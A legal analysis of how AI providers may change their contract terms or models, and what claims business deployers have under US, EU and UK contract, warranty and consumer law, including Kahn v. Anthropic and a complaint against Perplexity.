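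Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in an earlier ruling in the case, in June 2026, a judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege. A provider whose lawyers direct the testing of a new model might make the same argument when a deployer or a customer asks what it knew before release.

The agent theory would be harder to use against a company that only hosts a general model. The deployer usually writes the instructions and decides what to do with each answer, so the provider has a good argument that nobody delegated a decision to it. That argument is weaker for a provider that sells a finished tool for ranking or rejecting applicants. The theory comes from statutes that expressly cover agents, so it does not help a traveler who was wrongly promised a refund or a patient who was given the wrong dose. They would have to sue the provider in negligence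 or product liability.

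## When new contract terms bind the customer

The travel agency's claim for its money back depends mainly on its contract with the provider, which the provider may have rewritten since the agency signed up. Many online contracts contain a unilateral modification clause, which lets one party change the terms or the service without the other's fresh agreement. A provider could use the clause to change only the model, which raises different questions, or to change the terms, for example by lowering the most it will pay in damages.

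In the United States, a new term generally binds the other party only if that party had notice of it and assented to it, through words or conduct. Courts have worked out what counts as notice and assent mostly in disputes about arbitration clauses, which send a claim to a private decision-maker instead of a court. Nearly all the people resisting those clauses were consumers or workers, and none of the leading cases involves an AI provider, so a deployer that relies on them is arguing by analogy.

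### Changes posted on a website

Joe Douglas bought long-distance telephone service from America Online. Talk America took over the business and posted a new contract on its website that added charges, an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions, and switched the governing law to New York's. Douglas said nobody told him. The company charged his credit card automatically, so he had no reason to visit the site, and he kept using the service for four years.

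In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), often called *Douglas v. Talk America*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, threw out a trial judge's order that Douglas arbitrate. The judges reasoned that a revised contract is only an offer and that nobody can accept an offer without knowing about it, so continued use of a service can count as acceptance only after proper notice. They added that parties have no duty to keep checking a contract for changes. To do that, Douglas would have had to visit the provider's website every day and compare every word.

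*Amending Terms of Service* (2007), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the judges did not mention whether Douglas had originally agreed that the company could amend the contract by posting a new one. A provider whose terms include a clause allowing changes can argue that its deployers consented in advance.

Amazon made that argument in the Ninth Circuit case *Jackson v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2023). Drickey Jackson delivered packages in his own car for the Amazon Flex program. The terms he accepted in 2016 let Amazon change them by giving notice, treated further deliveries as acceptance, and made drivers responsible for reviewing the agreement regularly. Amazon claimed that it had emailed drivers new terms in 2019 with a broader arbitration clause. When Jackson sued over alleged spying on drivers' closed Facebook groups, Amazon asked the court to apply the 2019 clause.

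The Ninth Circuit held that a company relying on a new term must prove both notice and assent. Amazon had not produced the email, described its contents or shown that Jackson received it. The judges wrote that making drivers monitor the agreement for changes "stands the law's notice requirement on its head". They acknowledged that the drivers were not consumers, but thought it just as unreasonable to expect a worker or contractor to check a contract constantly. The 2016 terms therefore applied, and two of the three judges held that the arbitration clause in those terms did not cover the spying claim.

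The court did not reject email as a form of notice. It distinguished two trial court rulings, involving Uber and Facebook, in which the companies could show what their emails contained. In *Miller v. Amazon.com* (2023), a Ninth Circuit case brought by other Flex drivers, the judges described most of the drivers as having accepted the 2019 terms by working or using the app after the October 2019 email. Amazon lost that appeal too, but for a different reason.

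### Emails that nobody read

In *Sifuentes v. Dropbox, Inc.* (2022), a judge in the Northern District of California held that Dropbox had to prove a customer had notice of new terms, even though he had accepted terms that allowed later revisions. David Sifuentes had ticked a box to accept those terms when he opened his account in 2011. In 2014 Dropbox added an arbitration clause and emailed users a plain explanation, with a form for opting out. When Sifuentes later sued over a 2012 data breach, the judge refused to send the case to arbitration because Dropbox could not show that he had opened the email, and nothing inside the service had alerted him to the change. The judge added that even if the email was clear enough, Sifuentes had done nothing that unambiguously showed agreement, such as clicking a button.

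Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows online contracts, hoped the appeals court would correct the ruling. In a post on his blog, *Dropbox's TOS Amendment Fails (And If This Opinion Stands, Yours Will Too)*, he advised that a business that wants certainty has to make users click to accept new terms of service (TOS).

Four years later, in *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc* (2026), a Ninth Circuit panel accepted much less than a click as agreement to new terms. Tile makes small tracking devices, and the plaintiffs alleged that stalkers had used them to follow people. In October 2023 Tile emailed account holders a link to new terms and warned that anyone who used its apps on or after November 26 would be agreeing to them. Melissa Broad found the email in her spam folder the following January, and a plaintiff known as Jane Doe never knew that Tile had sent it. Both opened the app after the deadline.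 In the district court, Judge Rita Lin had held that neither agreed to the new terms.

The Ninth Circuit reversed her. It asked whether the two had "inquiry notice", which means that a reasonably careful user would have gone on to read the terms, even if these users did not. The judges thought account holders should expect updates at the address they registered, and that the email was clear. They held it against Tile that it had given no other notice, such as a pop-up that users had to click, but found the email sufficient overall. Opening the app after the deadline counted as assent. Tile's earlier terms had promised not to enforce material changes to the arbitration section unless users expressly agreed, and the judges treated use of the app after the warning as express agreement. They wrote that a mass email would not be enough in every case.

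In August 2026 another Ninth Circuit panel reached the opposite result in *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher Scientific, Inc* (2026). Thermo Fisher had sent Scott Rickes, an employee, four emails about a new arbitration agreement and treated staff who did not opt out within 45 days as having accepted it. Its records did not show that Rickes had viewed any of the emails. The judges held that his silence was not assent, even though he stayed in the job after the deadline.

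### Where the rulings conflict

The Tile and Thermo Fisher rulings differ partly because of what each company had asked people to do. Broad and Doe used an app after Tile had warned that using it would count as agreement, while Rickes merely kept working and did not opt out. But neither Doe nor Rickes had seen the company's email. The Tile ruling is even harder to reconcile with the Dropbox one, because Sifuentes also kept his account after a clear email.

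*Douglas* and *Jackson* are published opinions, so they bind later panels and federal trial judges in the region. The Tile and Thermo Fisher rulings are unpublished, so other judges may find them persuasive but do not have to follow them. The Dropbox order comes from a trial judge and binds no other court. All of these judges applied state contract law, in most cases California's, and the California Supreme Court has the final word on California law.

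The Tile ruling also has weaknesses that a deployer could use. In his blog post *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*, Eric Goldman complains that the judges never examined what Tile's terms provided about amendments in general, and that they turned the test for inquiry notice into a new weighing of factors. He also asks whether users have notice of everything in their spam folders. The judges cited the Ninth Circuit's published opinion in *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025) for the point that notice depends closely on the facts. In *Godun*, which concerned terms that users were seeing for the first time, the court found no meeting of the minds between a website and its users.

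Rickes won partly because he had never agreed that his employer could change the rules. The Ninth Circuit contrasted his case with a 2019 case in another appeals court, where a Morgan Stanley employee had signed a contract authorizing later changes to the dispute process. A deployer that accepted a change clause when it signed up looks more like that employee than like Rickes. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Ballard Spahr, also caution in *When Arbitration Emails Go Unread* that courts are often stricter about assent in employment cases than in consumer ones.

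### What a change clause can reach

Proper notice does not let a company make any change it likes. In 1992 Bank of America put half-page inserts into customers' monthly statements announcing that either side could now take any dispute to arbitration or to a court-appointed referee. The cardholders' agreements allowed the bank to change "any term, condition, service or feature" of an account.

In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), the California Court of Appeal held that the bank could not use its change-of-terms clause to add an arbitration requirement by notice alone. The court read the clause as covering the subjects that the original contract dealt with, such as interest and fees, and that contract did not address how to resolve disputes. The court also applied the implied covenant of good faith, a duty that US courts read into contracts not to use contractual discretion to defeat the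 other side's bargain. It reasoned that the bank had given up the chance to require arbitration when it wrote the contract and could not regain it later through a general power to change terms.

The court contrasted a 1985 case in which customers of Crocker National Bank had agreed to pay its "present and future" charges. Crocker could raise its fee for bounced checks because customers had accepted that charges would vary, though it had to set the fee in good faith. But a company can lack the power to change a term even when the term falls within the contract's original subject matter. The judges also discussed a 1924 case about a savings bank that had promised interest on all deposits. The bank's rules allowed amendments without notice or consent, but the court in that case would not let it stop paying interest on dormant accounts by amending its rules.

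A deployer could use *Badie* against a provider that adds an arbitration clause or a liability cap to a contract that never had one. The case would help much less against a provider that lowers an existing cap, because the original contract already capped liability.

### Promises that a company can rewrite at will

The Bank of America judges gave another reason for limiting the clause, which was that if the bank could rewrite everything, customers might argue that its promises were illusory. An illusory promise leaves the person making it free to do nothing, so the other side gets nothing in exchange and a court will not enforce the bargain.

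In *Harris v. Blockbuster Inc.*, decided in the Northern District of Texas in 2009, customers sued because Blockbuster's online rental service had passed their film choices to Facebook, which showed them to their friends. The customers had ticked a box accepting terms that included arbitration. The same terms let Blockbuster change anything at its sole discretion, with or without notice, as soon as it posted the change. The judge held the arbitration clause illusory because Blockbuster could rewrite it after a dispute arose and apply the new version to that dispute, even though Blockbuster had not tried to do so.

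The judge followed a 2008 appeals ruling in favor of distributors of Amway household products. Amway could change its rules, including those on arbitration, just by publishing the change. The judge contrasted that case with a Texas Supreme Court case involving Halliburton, an oilfield services company. Halliburton's arbitration agreement survived because amendments could not affect disputes the company already knew about, and because Halliburton had to give employees ten days' notice before ending the program.

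A deployer has to use this doctrine carefully. The Blockbuster judge struck down only the arbitration clause, not the rental contract. But if the travel agency persuaded a court that the provider had promised nothing, it would have no contract to sue on. Its better argument is that the provider's power to change terms has limits, as *Badie* suggests. There, the California Court of Appeal explained that a power to vary the price or the performance does not make a contract illusory if the party holding it must use it reasonably.

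### Disputes that arose before the change

A provider might also try to apply new terms to an update that has already caused harm. Bank of America similarly declared in its insert that the new rule covered "all past and future transactions". A deployer can reply that it already had a claim when the terms changed, and that courts are reluctant to find that someone has given up an existing claim. This reply is strongest if the provider's notice did not mention past events and the deployer got nothing in return.

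Once a lawsuit has begun, judges can also regulate what a company sends to the people suing it. The staffing company TEKsystems introduced an arbitration agreement while a class action against it was pending. The Ninth Circuit upheld a trial judge's refusal to order arbitration, according to the law firm Proskauer (*Avery v. TEKsystems, Inc*, 2026). Covington (2026), another law firm, reports that the appeals judges called the company's messages misleading and confirmed that trial judges may refuse to enforce agreements introduced this way.

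New arbitration clauses can still affect older disputes because they change who decides a claim, not how much the company owes. The Tile judges let the arbitrator decide which claims the new terms covered. An arbitrator, not a judge, could therefore decide whether a lower cap applies to a deployer's loss from last month.

### How a business deployer's position differs

Some of this protection exists because ordinary people do not go looking for legal terms. The *Jackson* judges drew on a draft summary of consumer contract law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The draft requires reasonable notice of a new term and a reasonable opportunity to reject it, but it covers only consumers. Companies can still rely on the rule that nobody can accept an offer they don't know about, because that rule is part of general contract law. Amazon's drivers and Amway's distributors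 were not consumers either, although they had far less legal help than most companies.

A business will usually find it harder than a consumer to deny that it had notice of new terms. It may have given the provider an address for legal notices, and its staff may regularly log in to an account page where the provider can require them to click through the terms. A court would probably expect a company to read notices from an important supplier. If the employee who manages the account receives a notice and tells nobody, the law will generally treat the company as having received it.

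Continued use also works differently for a deployer. Photobucket, a photo storage service, tried to apply new terms to people who had left old pictures in their accounts. According to *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog, the court held that leaving photos in an account after nearly ten years without logging in was not "continued use". The travel agency's software sends requests all day, and the provider would argue that every request is use of the service. The agency could answer that its software runs automatically, and that no employee who knew of the new terms had decided to keep using the service. None of these rulings involved automated requests. The Tile approach would favor the provider if its notice was good enough, whether or not anyone at the agency had read it.

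A large deployer can avoid most of this uncertainty by negotiating a contract that only a signed amendment can change. It should also check whether the contract incorporates policies on the provider's website, because the provider may be able to edit those without a signature.

### A lower cap a week before the update

Suppose the agency's contract limits damages to the previous twelve months' fees, or $120,000. The contract lets the provider change terms by email and treats use after a stated date as acceptance. On June 1 the provider emails the agency that from June 8 the limit will be three months' fees, or $30,000. On June 8 the provider makes the unannounced update, and over the next ten days the agency suffers its $700,000 loss. Assume that the agency can prove a breach of contract and that a court would enforce either limit. The agency can then recover $30,000 if the new terms bind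 it and $120,000 if they don't.

| What happened after June 1 | Limit likely to apply |
|---|---|
| An administrator at the agency clicked to accept the new terms | $30,000 |
| An administrator read the email, and the software kept sending requests after June 8 | Probably $30,000 |
| The email went to an old address that nobody checks, and the software kept sending requests | Uncertain |
| The provider cannot show what it sent, or only posted the terms online | $120,000 |
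| The contract required a signed amendment, and nobody signed one | $120,000 |

No published decision settles the uncertain case. The provider would rely on the Tile ruling and the contract's change clause, and the agency would rely on the Dropbox and Thermo Fisher rulings.

Even if an administrator read the email, the agency could argue that a week was too short to reject the new terms, because it would have had to move its assistant to another provider and test it by June 8. Tile gave its users at least 26 days, and they only had to stop opening an app. But the right to a reasonable opportunity to reject comes from consumer law, so a court might not extend it to a company.

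The agency's better argument is that the provider breached its duty of good faith. If the provider's tests had already shown by June 1 that the new version gave more wrong answers, the agency can argue that the provider changed the terms to pass on a loss it could foresee. The argument is weak if the provider had drafted the same change for all its customers months earlier. Under *Badie* the agency would not have to prove a bad motive, because unreasonable conduct is enough. It would still need the provider's test results and drafting history to show what the provider knew, and getting them could use up much of the $90,000.

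The date of the update could also change the result. If the provider had changed the model on June 3, the first five days of losses would fall before the new limit took effect. The provider would argue that the lower limit applies to losses from June 8 onward. The agency would reply that its whole claim arose on June 3, when the old limit was still in force.

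## When a provider may change the model under existing terms

Most upstream updates change the model or how the provider serves it, but leave the deployer's terms the same. Rulings such as *Douglas*, which address whether a customer had notice of new terms and accepted them, do not settle these disputes. The travel agency accepted its terms when it signed up, so a court would ask whether those terms allowed the provider's change.

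### What the terms allow

OpenAI's business agreement is unusually specific about updates. The May 2025 version says OpenAI "may update the Services periodically". If an update materially reduces the services' functionality, OpenAI must notify the deployer at its account email address, but not necessarily in advance. The deployer then has five business days to choose to end the agreement, which takes thirty days' written notice. The five-day wording was still in place on August 19, 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

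Five business days is a short time to discover a problem. If the provider in the invented example had the same clause and emailed the agency on the day of the update, a Monday, the agency would have until the following Monday to decide whether to leave. It took ten days to notice the rise in wrong promises, so its right to leave would have lapsed by then.

Leaving can also cost money if the deployer has committed to a minimum spend. The unpaid part falls due as soon as the agreement ends, unless the deployer terminates "for cause". That phrase most naturally refers to a breach by OpenAI, so OpenAI could argue that it excludes a deployer that leaves because of a permitted update. If the agency had committed to $120,000 for the year, paid in monthly installments, and left after four months, it might still owe $80,000. The update clause would not compensate it for the $700,000 it had already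 lost.

Deployers have even less protection when they use features that OpenAI offers on a beta or evaluation basis, because the right to leave does not cover them. OpenAI may change its beta services at any time without notice, and it accepts no liability for them. OpenAI's *Service Terms* also let it remove any GPT, a custom version of ChatGPT that a user builds, at any time, for any reason, without notice.

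Anthropic's terms give it several ways to stop or change a service. ConductAtlas (2026) quotes a May 2026 version of Anthropic's commercial terms that lets either side end the contract without giving a reason, although Anthropic must give thirty days' notice. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic may also suspend service because of security risks, legal restrictions or changes by its own suppliers, and it disclaims liability for the resulting losses. Some customers get extra models or capabilities through trusted-access programs, which Anthropic may change or end "with notice, if any". Anthropic promises to email customers when it updates its commercial terms and several related policies, but that promise doesn't cover changes to its models.

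Google's terms for Google Maps, as quoted by ConductAtlas, use wording close to OpenAI's. Google may update, modify or discontinue the Maps services, and it promises to notify customers of changes that materially reduce their features. These terms do not govern Gemini, but Facchini found that Google reserves a similar right over its models.

Buying through a reseller may not change this, since Anthropic's own terms apply to Claude even on Amazon Bedrock. Carahsoft, a reseller to the US government, supplies an OpenAI agreement with OpenAI's usual wording on updates and termination. Most of the retirement dates that providers announce are in their documentation, outside these contracts.

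### How a court would read an update clause

A court would start with the wording of the contract. Suppose the agency's contract contains OpenAI's clause. The provider would argue that replacing a model with a newer one is an "update", and that even a harmful update is allowed because the clause expressly covers updates that reduce functionality. The agency would answer that the same clause requires the provider to notify customers of a material reduction. A provider that made such a change without telling customers would then have broken the contract, even if it had the right to make the change.

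The dispute would then depend on what "functionality" means. The provider could argue that it means what the service can do, and that the model still answers requests and may do better than its predecessor on most tasks. OpenAI's agreement also makes the deployer solely responsible for judging whether the answers are accurate enough for its use. The agency could reply that a service that makes eight times as many wrong promises has lost some of its functionality. If both readings are reasonable, courts can interpret a standard term against the company that wrote it, but they do this less readily when the other party is a business with its own lawyers.

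A court would also read the right to update together with the provider's other promises. OpenAI warrants that its services will conform in all material respects to its documentation. If the documentation described a dated model name as fixed when the provider quietly replaced the model behind it, the agency could argue that a general right to update does not override that specific description.

Even a very broad power to change terms may not let a company take away the substance of what the customer bought. The savings bank discussed in *Badie* could amend its rules without consent, but it could not use that power to stop paying the interest it had promised. A deployer could argue by analogy that the same limit applies to a hosted model, and the strength of that argument would depend on what the deployer bought. A deployer that uses an alias has bought access to whatever model the provider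 currently recommends, and a redirect still provides that. A deployer that chose a pinned version has a better claim to have bought a particular model, and its claim is strongest if the provider secretly sends its requests to a smaller, cheaper model while charging the old price.

The health company would have a harder time holding the provider liable if a new safety filter made its assistant refuse every question about doses. The update would have made the assistant useless, but the provider could say that it sold a general model and never agreed to support that use.

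A provider might argue that its right to end the contract on thirty days' notice also lets it make a smaller change without notice, but notice of termination would have given the agency thirty days to move its assistant elsewhere. The termination right could still reduce the agency's compensation, because courts often refuse damages for the period after the other side could lawfully have ended the contract. In the invented example, the whole loss fell within ten days, so that limit would not help the provider.

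### Express rights and good faith

The agency could also rely on the implied covenant of good faith, arguing that the provider used its power to change the model in a way that deprived the agency of what it had bargained for. In California the main obstacle is *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development* (1992). Carma rented office space and asked to sublet part of it. The lease let the landlord respond by ending the lease and renting directly to the proposed subtenant, and the landlord ended it to collect the higher rent. The California Supreme Court found no breach, because the covenant cannot forbid what a contract expressly permits.

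The California Court of Appeal applied the rule to a discretionary power in *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995). Warner held the rights to early recordings by the singer Tom Waits under a contract that let it choose not to market them. It turned down a licensing deal because Waits objected, and Third Story Music, which shared in the income, sued. The court held that it could limit such an express power only where the contract would otherwise be illusory. Warner's contract was binding without any limit because Warner had paid a guaranteed sum. A provider could make the same argument, since it has promised to answer requests and to provide the service its documentation describes.

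*Locke v. Warner Bros.* (1997) helps deployers. The studio had agreed to pay the director Sondra Locke and consider her film projects, but it kept the final choice. She alleged that it had never intended to make a film with her and rejected everything she proposed. The California Court of Appeal let her claim go to trial because a party with discretion must exercise it honestly.

All three cases are about much older kinds of business, so they would apply to a dispute over a model update only by analogy. Together they suggest that a provider's reasons matter less when the contract specifically permits the change and more when it leaves the decision to the provider's judgment. "May update the Services periodically" is somewhere between the two, because it plainly permits updates but does not mention a change that the provider knows will harm a group of customers. *Badie* would help the agency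 here, because the court expected a party with the power to change terms to use it reasonably.

The provider's motive could then matter. Replacing a model to close a security hole is an honest use of the power, even if it harms some deployers. Secretly moving paying customers to a weaker model to save computing costs looks much more like taking back part of what they bought. OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts is closer to the first case, because the company seems to have misjudged the update and reversed it within days.

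Good-faith claims can also fail before trial. In its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a lawsuit by Musi, a music streaming company whose app Apple had removed from its App Store after complaints that the app violated intellectual property rights. Musi had alleged that Apple breached its developer agreement and the covenant of good faith. An app developer depends on Apple's platform much as a deployer depends on a hosted model, but Apple removed an app rather than altering a service that Musi was paying for.

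### Kahn v. Anthropic

A recent case against Anthropic tests some of these arguments, although it concerns usage limits rather than the quality of a model's answers. Karl Kahn and Solomon Smith subscribed to Claude Max, an individual plan that allows more use of Anthropic's models than the cheaper Pro plan. Anthropic advertised the $100 version as giving "5x more usage than Pro" and the $200 version as giving 20 times more. Those multiples applied to each five-hour session, but subscribers also had weekly limits, which did not rise in proportion.

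Kahn's *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026) calculated the difference between plans from the emails Anthropic sent in July 2025 to announce the weekly limits. Most Pro users could expect 40 to 80 hours a week with Sonnet 4, compared with 140 to 280 hours on the $100 plan (3.5 times as much) and 240 to 480 on the $200 plan (six times as much). Subscribers could not easily make this comparison because each group received only its own figures. Kahn also alleged that one five-hour session of full use could take up 15% of the weekly allowance on the $200 plan, so about seven such sessions would exhaust it.

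Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that its terms clearly referred to use per session, according to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026), and that it had made no promise of fixed rates, according to the headline of Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. On November 6, 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the Northern District of California ruled on the case's six claims.

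| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Consumers Legal Remedies Act, a California law against deceptive sales practices | Smith's claim continues; Kahn's dismissed |
| California's unfair competition law | Dismissed |
| California's false advertising law | Dismissed |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Continues |
| Breach of contract | Continues |
| Implied covenant of good faith | Dismissed |

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Tse found that monthly subscribers could reasonably expect five or 20 times more use per month. At this stage he had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*, quotes his objection that the explanation about sessions was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages". The order allows the plaintiffs to amend the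 dismissed claims.

The contract claim survived even though small print on Anthropic's sales pages said that prices and plans were subject to change at its discretion. The plaintiffs mainly complain that the plans never provided the advertised amount. A right to change a plan later is not an obvious defense to that complaint, so the ruling gives little guidance on how far such a right extends.

The good-faith claim was closer to an upstream update, and it failed. It apparently centered on Anthropic tightening usage limits during billing periods, and Constantin reports that Tse rejected that argument. The plaintiffs can try to improve the claim, but the result fits the California decisions that make it hard to use the covenant of good faith to challenge an express right.

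The Consumers Legal Remedies Act protects people who buy goods or services for personal, family or household use. Kahn's claim under the Act failed because he had not given enough detail to show that he used Claude Max personally, not commercially. Tse rejected Anthropic's separate argument that a Max subscription was neither a good nor a service, so Smith's claim could continue.

A deployer buys a model for its business, so it cannot use this law. Much like Kahn, it is left with claims for contract and negligent misrepresentation. For these it would need a specific statement comparable to "20x", such as marketing in which the provider says a named model will not change. A business contract may also state that it replaces everything the parties said beforehand, which would make it harder to rely on a sales page.

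Tse has not decided whether Anthropic misled anyone. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026), the plaintiffs had until December 2, 2026 to amend their claims. If they did not, Anthropic has until December 16 to answer the current version. In November Anthropic replaced the $200 plan with Ultra, which it advertises as giving ten times Pro's weekly capacity.

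### The complaint against Perplexity

On June 17, 2026, two users of Perplexity, an AI search service, filed a proposed class action in the same court. Their case is closer to an upstream update because it concerns which model answered. According to Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (2026), they allege that the company sharply cut access to its Deep Research feature for subscribers to its $20-a-month Pro plan. They also allege that it sent subscribers' queries to less capable models without adequately telling them.

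The timing of the alleged cuts could matter as much as their size. Konnath (2026), in *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*, describes a complaint alleging that Perplexity sold fixed-term contracts and then reduced the service partway through without notice. A customer who pays monthly can leave before the next payment, but one who bought a year in advance has already paid for months of the better service. The same reasoning would help a deployer with a minimum commitment.

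The users' claims were still allegations when the two reports appeared, the day after filing. Perplexity had not yet answered in court and no judge had considered the claims, so the case gives deployers no ruling to cite, though its argument may be worth following.

### Changes to consumer services in the European Union

European Union law is more specific about changes to digital services, but it mainly protects consumers. Article 19 of the 2019 Digital Content Directive, which member states have put into national law, applies when a trader supplies digital content or a digital service over a period of time. Unless a change is needed to keep the service as promised, the trader may make it only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason, it costs the consumer nothing extra, and the trader explains it clearly.

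If the change harms the consumer's access to the service or use of it in more than a minor way, the trader must give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep. The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within thirty days of the notice or the change, whichever comes later. This right does not apply if the trader lets the consumer keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract.

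The agency cannot use these rights against its provider, because the directive defines a consumer as a person acting outside their trade or business. Member states may extend the protection to small companies and start-ups. A deployer is more likely to be the trader under Article 19. Suppose 1,000 consumers each pay €120 for a year of lessons from a language-tutoring app, and halfway through the year an update to the underlying model makes the tutor much worse. If they all leave and get back the unused half of their payments, the app's owner loses €60,000.

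The app's owner could not have warned consumers in time without a warning from its provider, or let them keep the old tutor unless the provider had kept the old model running. The owner might argue that Article 19 covers only changes the trader itself makes. Consumers could then rely on another part of the directive, which requires a continuing service to match the contract throughout its term. These arguments come from the directive's wording, not from a ruling on a model update.

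Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes one that lets a supplier alter the product or service without a valid reason. In *RWE Vertrieb*, a 2013 case about gas prices, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company relying on a power to vary its charges has to explain the reasons and method beforehand and give customers a right to leave that they can use in practice. A term such as "We may update the service at any time" would be vulnerable under that approach.

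This directive also leaves out business customers, but some national laws protect them. Germany's Civil Code lets courts strike down unreasonable standard terms in contracts between companies. It also invalidates standard terms that let a provider change the promised service, unless the change is reasonable for the other side. That rule applies directly only to consumer contracts, but German courts use it as a guide when they review business contracts.

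### Business customers in the United Kingdom

British law gives a deployer a more direct argument. Section 3 of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 applies when one business deals on another's written standard terms. The company that wrote the terms cannot rely on a term to provide something "substantially different from that which was reasonably expected", or nothing at all, unless the term was reasonable when the parties made the contract. That company must prove the term was reasonable.

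The provider would reply that nobody who signed a contract allowing updates could reasonably expect the model to stay the same. That argument is stronger against a deployer that used an alias than against one that chose a pinned version. The agency could answer that it expected updates, but not an unannounced one that multiplied its error rate by eight. Whether the clause was reasonable might depend on how much notice it required and whether the customer had a practical way to leave. Even if the clause was found unreasonable, the agency would still have to show which promise the provider had broken.

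*Timeload v. British Telecommunications* (1995) is a useful comparison, although the English cases on section 3 are about other services. BT's terms let it withdraw a telephone service on a month's notice, and it tried to take back a number that Timeload used for an enquiry line. The Court of Appeal kept a temporary order against BT in place. The judges thought it arguable that a customer could expect to keep the number unless BT had a good reason for withdrawing it, and that BT's clause might not override that expectation, but they did not finally decide the point.

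In *Paragon Finance v. Nash* (2001), the same court held that section 3 did not cover a lender's power to set interest rates, because setting a rate was not part of the lender's performance of the contract. A provider performs its contract by answering requests, so a model change fits the section better than a price change does. The court also held that the lender could not set rates dishonestly, for an improper purpose or arbitrarily. English law has no general duty of good faith in contracts, so a deployer would rely on this narrower limit.

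A separate law, the Consumer Rights Act 2015, protects consumers in the UK. If a trader may modify digital content, the content must still be of satisfactory quality and match its description after the change. The Act expressly covers changes by a third party, so a company that sells a consumer app could not avoid these requirements by arguing that its model provider made the change.

Whether section 3 applies also depends on which law governs the contract. It does not apply if English law governs only because the parties chose it, so a Texan deployer could not gain its protection by choosing English law in a contract with a Californian provider. A British deployer that agrees to California law would normally lose the protection too, unless it could show that the provider imposed that choice mainly to evade the Act.

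## Warranty disclaimers and liability caps

A provider with the right to update a model can still owe damages if the service no longer matches what the provider promised. A warranty is a promise about the nature or quality of what a seller supplies. US law adds some warranties to a sale even when the contract doesn't mention them, and providers write disclaimers largely to remove these warranties.

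### The warranties a deployer would start with

The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a model law that almost every US state has enacted in some form. Article 2 governs sales of goods and provides for three warranties. Courts developed the warranty rules in cases about machinery, crops and packaged software, so a deployer that relies on those rules after a model update is arguing by analogy.

Under Section 2-313, a seller gives an express warranty by stating a fact about the goods, making a promise about them, describing them or showing a sample, if this becomes part of "the basis of the bargain". The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. Praise and opinion don't count, so a provider promises nothing by calling a model its smartest yet. But a court can test a provider's written statement that a model name always returns the same model.

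Under section 2-314, a merchant who deals in goods of a particular kind also promises that they are merchantable, meaning fit for their ordinary purposes. The travel agency would find this hard to use because a general language model has so many ordinary purposes. A model that wrongly promises refunds in 4% of conversations may still write, translate and summarize as well as its competitors. The agency would have a stronger claim if an update made the model return gibberish.

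Section 2-315 applies when the seller has reason to know the buyer's particular purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill to choose something suitable. If the provider's sales staff knew that the agency wanted a refund assistant and picked the model for it, the agency might have a claim. A deployer that signed up online and chose a model from a list probably would not have one.

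### Goods or services

Article 2 of the code covers "transactions in goods", meaning things that can be moved. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court treated software as goods and compared a program on a disk to music on a compact disc. A hosted model stays on the provider's machines, so the deployer never receives a copy. In *Conwell v. Gray Loon* (2009), the Indiana Supreme Court held that a contract to design and host a customer's website was not a sale of goods.

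A hosted model resembles the website in that the customer only gets access to it. It also resembles packaged software, because thousands of customers buy the same standard product and the provider does no custom work for them. Courts could reasonably treat it as either a good or a service, although "service" is the more natural label because the customer receives no copy. The ruling in Karl Kahn's case against Anthropic doesn't settle this, because Judge Tse applied a consumer statute that covers both goods and services.

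If the model is a service, ordinary contract law applies instead of the code. The deployer loses the promise of merchantability, and in many states gets only an implied promise that the provider will work with reasonable care. The agency would then have to prove that the provider was careless in making or releasing the update, and the provider holds most of the evidence. An express promise binds the provider under either body of law, so deployers have good reason to look for one.

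### How a disclaimer removes a warranty

Section 2-316 lets a seller disclaim the two implied warranties. A written disclaimer of merchantability must be conspicuous and use the word "merchantability," and a disclaimer of fitness for a particular purpose must be in writing and conspicuous. Phrases such as "as is" usually remove both warranties. Providers can't be sure a court will classify their models as services, so they tend to draft their contracts as if the code applied.

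The disclaimer in OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement is in capital letters, names merchantability and fitness, and describes the services as "as is". OpenAI does not promise that the services will meet the customer's expectations, that the model's answers will be accurate, or that it will correct defects. These three exclusions were still in the terms that ConductAtlas captured in July 2026. Between two businesses, wording like this would normally remove the implied warranties.

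An express warranty is harder to remove. Under the code, courts must read a promise and a disclaimer as consistent where that is reasonable. Otherwise, the promise prevails, subject to limits on evidence from outside the written contract. For example, a dealer that sells a 2024 truck "as is" does not have to repair it, but cannot deliver a 2019 truck instead.

### What AI companies' terms disclaim

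Most surveys of AI terms look at contracts with consumers. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as of November 6, 2025. Two people read each service's terms against 59 questions and resolved their differences. All six companies disclaimed warranties, and none gave any assurance about performance, stability or accuracy. All but Google used the words "as is".

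The six companies also promised 30 days' notice of changes to their terms but reserved the right to change the service itself without notice. None described specific features that the customer was paying for. Pandit and colleagues argue that consumers cannot tell when a service has become worse, because the terms give them no standard to compare it with.

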